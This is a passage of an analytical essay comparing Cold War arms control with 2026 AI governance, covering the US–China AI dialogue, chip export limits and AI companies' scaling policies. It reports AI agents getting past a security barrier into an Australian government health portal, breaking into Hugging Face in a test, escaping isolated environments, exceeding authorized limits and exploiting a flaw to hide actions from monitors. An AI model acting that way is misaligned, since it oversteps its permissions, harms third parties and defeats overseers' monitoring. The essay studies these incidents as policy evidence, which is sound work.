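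Knopf's last point, which does concern the size of arsenals, is that the two governments could cut quickly when relations improved because they already had rules and methods from earlier negotiations. If he is right, treaties that did little to slow the buildup made the later reductions faster. Edelman argues instead that the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main obstacle to cuts, which would explain their speed without the earlier treaties. The evidence does not clearly favor either explanation, because no other pair of nuclear rivals has ended its hostility without earlier arms control.

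## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 and the chip export controls

The United States and China reached understandings on artificial intelligence in 2026 that do not limit what either country may build, whereas the Cold War treaties limited some weapons but not others. The two governments promised to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about incidents, and both acknowledged that they would go on competing. In the week of their leaders' November meeting, Washington also released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. This is a clear current case of rivals cooperating on safety while racing on capabilities.

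### From Lima to Beijing

The United States and China began government talks on AI under President Biden. According to CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, the two countries agreed to the talks after a 2023 summit in San Francisco, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

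The Lima statement restricts how a government uses AI, so it counts as a small arms control measure in Hedley Bull's broad sense. It was also an easy promise to make, because neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and neither can check whether the other is keeping its word. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reported in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

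That month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The American company Anthropic had recently withheld a model called Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. Bessent's aim partly resembles joint management, since the two leading powers would be trying to keep a technology from others. But he meant criminals and terrorists more than other states, and most governments would probably share the aim.

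### The September agreement in two versions

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At talks before the visit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). After the visit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

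The White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange "will occur by November 2026". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" whose next exchange "will occur in November 2026". Both give the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and both provide for a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, called "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. Neither text limits models, computing power or capabilities.

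The difference in names comes from Trump, who says that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. China did not confirm this. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The word matters little, but the lack of Chinese confirmation is a reason for caution about later American claims of agreements that China has not published.

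Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notice each side would owe the other. CCTV describes a case from June in which an AI agent made by the American company OpenAI was collecting health data in Australia when a security barrier stopped it. The agent found another way into a government health institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The September texts do not make clear whether Washington would have to report such a case to Beijing, since the victim was a third country and the agent belonged to a private company.

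It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organization, told CCTV he understood that it was already running, but five weeks later Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish it.

The leaders described the purpose of the talks differently. Before the meeting on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. He added that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Xi said that day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He called the competition "a race of catching up with one another" and wanted it "kept within bounds", but did not ask for it to stop.

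Both governments had described their aim as a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further, saying that fairness meant "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. If Washington accepted that reading, it would have to give up trying to stay ahead. Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

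### What the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

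Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese account included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control". The United States had not published its own account by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Two more specific claims about the meeting come from American interviews.

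Trump made the first claim to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be. The report is a weak source, because it quotes another of Trump's remarks from that day differently from a Singapore newspaper. Even if he used the phrase, guardrails that have not been defined do not restrain anyone. In a summit speech the same day, he rejected strong regulation of AI.

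Bessent made the second claim to CNBC on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the later one would leave small operations to machines. The published Chinese remarks concern human control of AI in general and do not mention military decisions.

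| Subject | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Statement by Biden and Xi | Agreed, with no means of checking |
| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments' texts | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments' texts | Agreed, but "incident" has no definition |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech of 10 November | An American expectation |
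| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's reported remark to NBC | Reported, with no content |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | Reported by one side, in two versions |
| Limits on capabilities | None | Not agreed or reported |

If China confirmed Bessent's broader version, it would extend the Lima promise from nuclear weapons to all weapons and would be the closest thing to arms control in the exchange. But an inspector cannot easily tell whether a person approved a strike, and a person's involvement may not prevent a mistake. CCTV, citing CNN, describes US forces at sea preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it carried nuclear material. At the last moment an officer checked and learned that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Boarding the ship would still have met Bessent's standard, because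 humans were involved at every stage.

### The export rule

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, released a rule on "remote access" to advanced chips. American law already restricted the sale of the best AI chips to Chinese companies. Bessent said the most advanced chip they could buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's H200. But they could still rent access to better chips in data centres in third countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had earlier advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

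Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The largest AI data centres have many times that number.

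The Bureau also tried to close the obvious ways around the threshold:

- It counts linked data centres together, as well as access through intermediaries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- It covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such a customer.
- It covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
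- It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that they will reach restricted buyers. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments.

The rule restricts access to computing power without banning it. Officials will review licence applications case by case, and companies may rent chips without a licence for systems that recommend products or posts. A company might also rent just under the threshold at several unconnected data centres, as chip designers have made products to stay within earlier export limits.

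The rule was to take effect when published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Bureau expected publication on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a summary dated 30 November, still gave that as the expected date. Lawyers also question the Bureau's authority. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary.

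The export rule contains the only numerical limit in this episode, but the United States imposed it on China alone, so it is not arms control. The rule is a way to seek what Maurer called advantage, and it does not require China's consent.

The same part of the American government is pursuing both the AI dialogue and the export controls. The Bureau said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the National Security Council. Six days before the rule's release, Bessent had offered to exchange AI testing methods with China. He sees no contradiction between the two policies. He told CNBC that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

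China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither side cancelled the Shenzhen meeting. Defenders can say the talks survived a serious dispute, though sceptics can answer that this was because they covered nothing either government cared about. Retaliation by Beijing would be a better test, especially if it involved the minerals that American chipmakers need.

### The case for the talks

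Officials and commentators on both sides argue that contact reduces the danger of the two countries misreading each other. Bessent made this the main purpose of the dialogue. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV that the company had discussed a practical "red telephone" between the two countries, modelled on the hotline of 1963. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, argues that Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that countries have a similar reason to cooperate on AI because none wants it to take over. Hinton places the nuclear cooperation in the 1950s, though most of it came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

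Others see value in regular meetings. Analysts quoted by CBS News thought the working groups set up in September could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the May summit had moved the subject of AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. American arguments for dialogue are usually more modest. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), engagement will consist of managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks, while the strategic competition continues unchanged.

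The argument about misreading is strong because the channel costs little and gives neither side an advantage. But the channel is useful only if it gives each government new information in time to act on it. In the Australian case the intruder was a company's software, so the American government could not have warned anyone until the company told it. The agreement would probably do more good if each government also required its own companies to report incidents quickly.

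### The case against

The simplest objection is that the talks restrain nobody. According to DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, analysts expected competition over AI, chips and rare earths to allow little beyond symbolic agreements. Although Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest meeting of the year, he told Bloomberg that it would not change America's choice to compete with China.

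Some American critics worry instead that engagement could weaken the United States. Democrats in Congress warned in September against loosening restrictions on chip sales to China. Kratsios's warning about global governance is close to the position of Trachtenberg, who accepts open lines of communication on nuclear weapons but opposes turning them into negotiations. So far these critics have had little to fear, since Washington tightened its chip controls during the talks.

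The legitimation charge against the talks is that they make the AI race look acceptable and take the place of limits on it. Stone made the same argument about the test ban, and Myrdal made it about the superpowers. Trump's remark in September is the best evidence for the charge. He told Americans that China, too, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and so used China's supposed agreement as a reason to have no new rules. Bessent's claim that the safeguards are separate from the competition could have a similar effect, because it suggests that a government can deal with the dangers of AI without slowing down.

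But Trump had opposed limits before the talks produced anything, and according to DNA he had called warnings of catastrophic AI risks a "hoax". The American military had its own reasons to adopt AI. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered it to bring AI into training, intelligence and combat faster to win the race. Kennedy and Obama promised new weapons to get their treaties, but officials did not have to do so to get the September agreement. The National Law Review calls the export rule "long-awaited", so the summit did not cause it either.

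Anyone claiming that the talks substitute for limits also needs to identify a limit that they displaced. There was one in 1969, when Nixon chose something narrower than the broad freeze Gerard Smith had proposed. In 2026 neither government is known to have offered the other a cap on computing power or model capabilities. The dialogue may still make such an offer less likely by letting both leaders say they are dealing with the problem. Evidence of its effect could come from domestic debates, where officials or companies might cite the talks as a reason to reject a law, or campaigners might cite them to demand one.

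Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They would have to agree on what counts as an incident before the incident channel could be useful, and publish the same wording on human involvement in military decisions to show that they share that commitment.

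## AI companies' safety frameworks and numerical limits

The leading AI companies have set rules for their own work that are more specific than anything Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026. Their policies on scaling, which means making AI models larger and more capable, name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards a developer must have in place before building or releasing such a model. The policies don't limit capability, so a company can keep building more capable models as long as its safeguards keep up. Critics have therefore said since 2023 that the policies give companies a licence to race.

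### How a scaling policy works

The idea came from ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy is a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer will notice when further scaling has become too dangerous, and will react. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy that September. It works in four steps:

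1. Anthropic names a threshold, such as the ability to help people with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
2. It decides which safeguards would make a model with that ability acceptable.
3. It tests its models as they improve.
4. If a model may have crossed the threshold, Anthropic puts the safeguards in place or stops.

In May 2025 Anthropic reached the fourth step with its model Claude Opus 4. It added classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, tightened security against theft of the model, and released the model the same day. The threshold led Anthropic to add safeguards it might otherwise have put off, but did not visibly delay the release.

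### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept this promise but changed some of the thresholds. Under the 2023 version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have required stricter safeguards. From 2024 it required only more tests, because Anthropic had decided that the ability was less dangerous at that level than it first thought. Anthropic needed only its own board's consent to make these changes, whereas a state needs its rival's consent to change a treaty limit.

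Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay its own work only in certain situations, mostly involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

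| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model and no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Try to match it, without necessarily delaying |
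| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race that worries the critics most. Anthropic has promised restraint where rivals are far behind or already careful, which is close to Gray's paradox applied to companies. Its reasoning has some merit, since a pause by the most careful developer might make the average model more dangerous. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it needed to. It told Business Insider, as quoted by the Indian news site Firstpost, that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

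In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company justifies continuing largely by pointing to risks that rivals create anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the report. These duties make the company's reasoning easier to criticize but do not oblige it to stop.

### Did the policies license scaling?

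Five weeks after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, the AI risk researcher Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), criticized the framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that it allowed "overselling while underdelivering" and painted a rosy picture of the risks. He wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name if a company could not rule out a 1% risk of human extinction, and he proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

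In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt discussed the fact that Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for its most dangerous future models. One comment said the policy was therefore "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", but added that this was probably "ok-ish".

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, published shortly before both of these criticisms. He thought that even early policies like Anthropic's reduced risk, because they made protective work urgent and raised the chance of a pause if that work fell behind. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, since not every company would adopt them.

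Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy undermined Christiano's first point and confirmed his second. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

It is harder to show that the policies made companies scale faster. Developers with weaker policies, or none, were also building larger models, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep up. GovAI credits the policies with serving as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which is evidence against the claim that voluntary measures removed the pressure for regulation. But California's law mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and does not name a capability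 at which they must stop.

### When OpenAI stopped

The best evidence against the critics comes from OpenAI, which halted some of its training twice in 2026. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. OpenAI also held back some larger training runs for longer, according to its *Path to Astra*.

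On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, and it suspended work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. Less than four weeks later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. As with Claude Opus 4, the threshold led to more safeguards and then a release, though this time it also caused a delay.

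The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some agents escaped their isolated environments through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access during training and resumed on 1 October.

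OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue, so companies do sometimes stop. But the two general pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified this.

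Both pauses also followed security failures, and neither depended on an agreement with a rival. Anthropic, which had once promised to pause, said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. An incident known to outsiders apparently mattered more than a written pledge.

### Pacing the frontier

By mid-August the leading companies had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described "pacing" as the "more anodyne term" and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

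Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, although he expected that progress would "still seem fast". His reasons were that models were beginning to help build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what uncontrolled agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

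The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarizes three steps that Amodei proposed. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

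Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, because a company can show evaluators its secrets without revealing them to a rival. Evaluators can report that a company is breaking its promises but cannot make it stop. Neither company promised on its own to observe a speed limit.

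Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, said that Amodei was right. But he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Slowing only releases would divert the competition into the laboratories, where each new model can help build the next. Evaluators with access to training could at least detect this.

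The plan also has elements of joint management. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States and its allies. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times saw an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei proposes to negotiate with authoritarian governments, but China would be negotiating from behind, much as the Soviet Union did over multiple-warhead missiles in 1970.

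Trump rejected a slowdown, and on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that it created no new legal duties.

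The accord supports the legitimation charge more strongly than the companies' pauses undermine it. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the September accord as a move away from that approach and towards what Trump called "self-policing". The accord let the president point to signed promises from six companies as calls for regulation grew. But both arrangements were voluntary and Trump already opposed strong regulation, so the accord probably did not displace a binding law.

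In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with the steps Anthropic was already taking towards them. He also defended what he calls a race to the top, Anthropic's strategy of building leading models and showing that careful practices can succeed commercially, so that others copy them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

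Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and that this induces its rivals to do both as well. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Altman's matching pledge on evaluators is good evidence that examples spread between companies, but it does not show that Anthropic had to be at the front to set one. Whether it did depends on whether rivals would copy a company they were beating.

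### Chips built to fit a limit

American export limits on AI chips are a better test of whether designers treat a ceiling as a target, because they contain exact numbers. Like the November 2026 rule, they are not arms control, because Washington imposed them on China.

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of powerful chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow links between them waste time. Nvidia's A100 ran at 600. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the company made a version for China, the A800, that cut the speed to 400 and changed almost nothing else. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in a similar way, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*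 (2023) reported.

A year later the government dropped the test of link speed and relied on total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values. Its score was 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the 2,400 at which exporters had to notify the government for a chip of its size.

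| Chip for China | US threshold | Chip's figure | Unrestricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | 600 GB per second between chips | 400 | A100: 600 |
| H800 (2023) | 600 GB per second between chips | 400 | H100: 900 |
| H20 (2024) | 2,400 total processing performance | 2,368 | H100: about 15,800 |

The H20 is a clear case of a company treating a limit as a target, since it came within 1.3% of the limit. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" with the H20 and two smaller chips. The A800 and H800 are weaker examples because both stayed a third below the threshold. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia was leaving room for a faster version later.

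The A800, H800 and H20 all show diversion towards capabilities the rules did not limit. The 2022 rule did not reduce the A800's computing power, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with software designed partly around their slower links. The 2023 rule limited computing power but not the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which matters most when a trained model is answering users. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, and SemiAnalysis expected it to be over 20% faster at answering users, although its processing score was about 85% lower. In April 2025 Washington began to require licences for the H20 as well, then agreed a few months later to grant them.

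A precise limit also helped Nvidia to defend its sales. A spokesperson told AI Business, in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, that the A800 "always meets the U.S. government's clear test". But the limits lowered the performance of each chip sold to China, contrary to the disarmers' charge that a ceiling draws forces upward. Without them, Nvidia would have sold China the A100 and the H100. The limits made Chinese companies' training slower and more expensive, though by less than you would expect from the gap between the figures.

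### Compute thresholds

Some laws use the computing power used in training as a sign that a model may be dangerous. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 export rule instead counts the chips a customer can access.

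There is little public evidence that developers keep their training below these thresholds. The nearest example is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in 2025 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could, at the time, improve its models more cheaply by spending more on the later stages of training. California's threshold is unlikely to have been the reason, because it became law the month after GPT-5's release.

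AI developers' incentives also differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia could lose the sale of a chip above the export limit, whereas a model above the European threshold brings extra duties that the largest companies already have for earlier models. Smaller developers have more reason to stay just below the threshold. Companies that adapt someone else's model have more reason to stay just below a separate limit, because European guidelines generally treat them as the new model's developer only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. If many models were just under either figure, that would be strong evidence that developers were treating the limits as targets, but most leading developers no longer publish how much computing power they use.

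## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI

The legitimation charge consists of six claims about how an agreement might help a buildup. The table shows how well the evidence supports each claim in ten cases. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing or suggests the opposite.

| Case | Diversion | Ceiling as target | Ratification price | Bargaining chip | Demobilization | Joint management |
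|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | **Supported** | **Supported** | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Mixed |
| Test ban, 1963 | **Supported** | Unsupported | **Supported** | Unsupported | **Supported** | Mixed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | **Supported** |
| SALT I, 1972 | Mixed | Unsupported | Mixed | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
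| Vladivostok and SALT II, 1974–79 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | **Supported** | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Reagan's response to the freeze, 1982–83 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Unsupported |
| New START, 2010 | Unsupported | **Supported** | **Supported** | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| US chip limits on China, from 2022 | **Supported** | **Supported** | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
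| AI companies' safety policies, from 2023 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Mixed | Mixed |
| US–China AI talks, 2026 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Mixed | Mixed |

Each claim has clear support in at least one case and at most three. Critics have written most about agreements that disappointed them, so a wider sample including quiet successes such as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 would probably show less support for the claims. The table includes the chip limits only to test the first two claims.

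### Which agreements help a buildup

Diversion occurred when a treaty limited one feature of a weapon and engineers already had a close substitute. Navies that could not build battleships built large cruisers, and weapons laboratories that could not test in the air tested underground. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences as a whole and left no obvious substitute.

A ceiling became a target when it was close to what planners already wanted, as with Soviet land-based missiles under SALT II and American launchers under New START. The United States never built up to the Vladivostok ceiling, which was far above its own plan. High ceilings therefore encouraged less building than disarmament advocates feared, but they also did less to restrain it.

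The concessions made to win ratification were clearest in 1963 and 2010, when a president needed two-thirds of the Senate and the treaty's doubters could name the programmes they wanted. Both treaties also imposed real limits, so such concessions can accompany restraint as well as replace it. The AI talks of 2026 required no such concessions because they needed no vote, but a later government can also drop them without one.

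The critique that arms control demobilizes public opposition has clear support only in 1963, when the test ban removed fallout, the harm that had brought most people into the campaign. Joint management by the leading powers appears wherever they feared newcomers, but the evidence for it is clear only in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Even so, many of the other states wanted that treaty.

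Several outcomes contradict the critics' argument. Under the Washington treaty, governments scrapped battleships they had already approved. Nixon's Safeguard missile defence brought a concession and was then closed. The freeze campaigners' later work helped persuade Congress to suspend nuclear tests in 1992.

### How AI differs from missiles

AI models are harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because a model is a file that its owner can copy and move. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, classes software as unobservable. The chips that train models are easier to find. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that chips could use cryptography to confirm how their owners used them without revealing the training process. Negotiators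 would therefore probably limit computing power, much as SALT's negotiators limited launchers.

Computing power has the same weakness as a measure, because algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. A single missile under SALT II could carry ten warheads. Similarly, at that rate, a fixed amount of computing power could do in just over two years what takes ten times as much today.

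Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies two problems this can create for inspectors. They may be unable to tell military uses from civilian ones, and if the technology is deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces, they will see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI poses both problems, but almost all technology has some military use, so overlap alone cannot rule out an agreement. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes too far in calling it structurally impossible to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. For example, a rule that a human must decide on nuclear launches restricts a military use without restricting civilian research.

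Governments controlled the missiles they negotiated over, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not stop American companies from racing one another unless Congress or a regulator turned it into rules for them. Those companies could then lobby for concessions of their own in return.

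The most serious difference is that a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in nuclear weapons was. By the 1970s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, which gave both a reason to accept limits. Daley warns that the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, which would remove that reason. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states may keep racing despite a high risk of catastrophe because they think losing would be worse. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Nobody knows whether an AI lead would last, but leaders who expect it to last would have less reason to accept a limit than Nixon or Brezhnev did.

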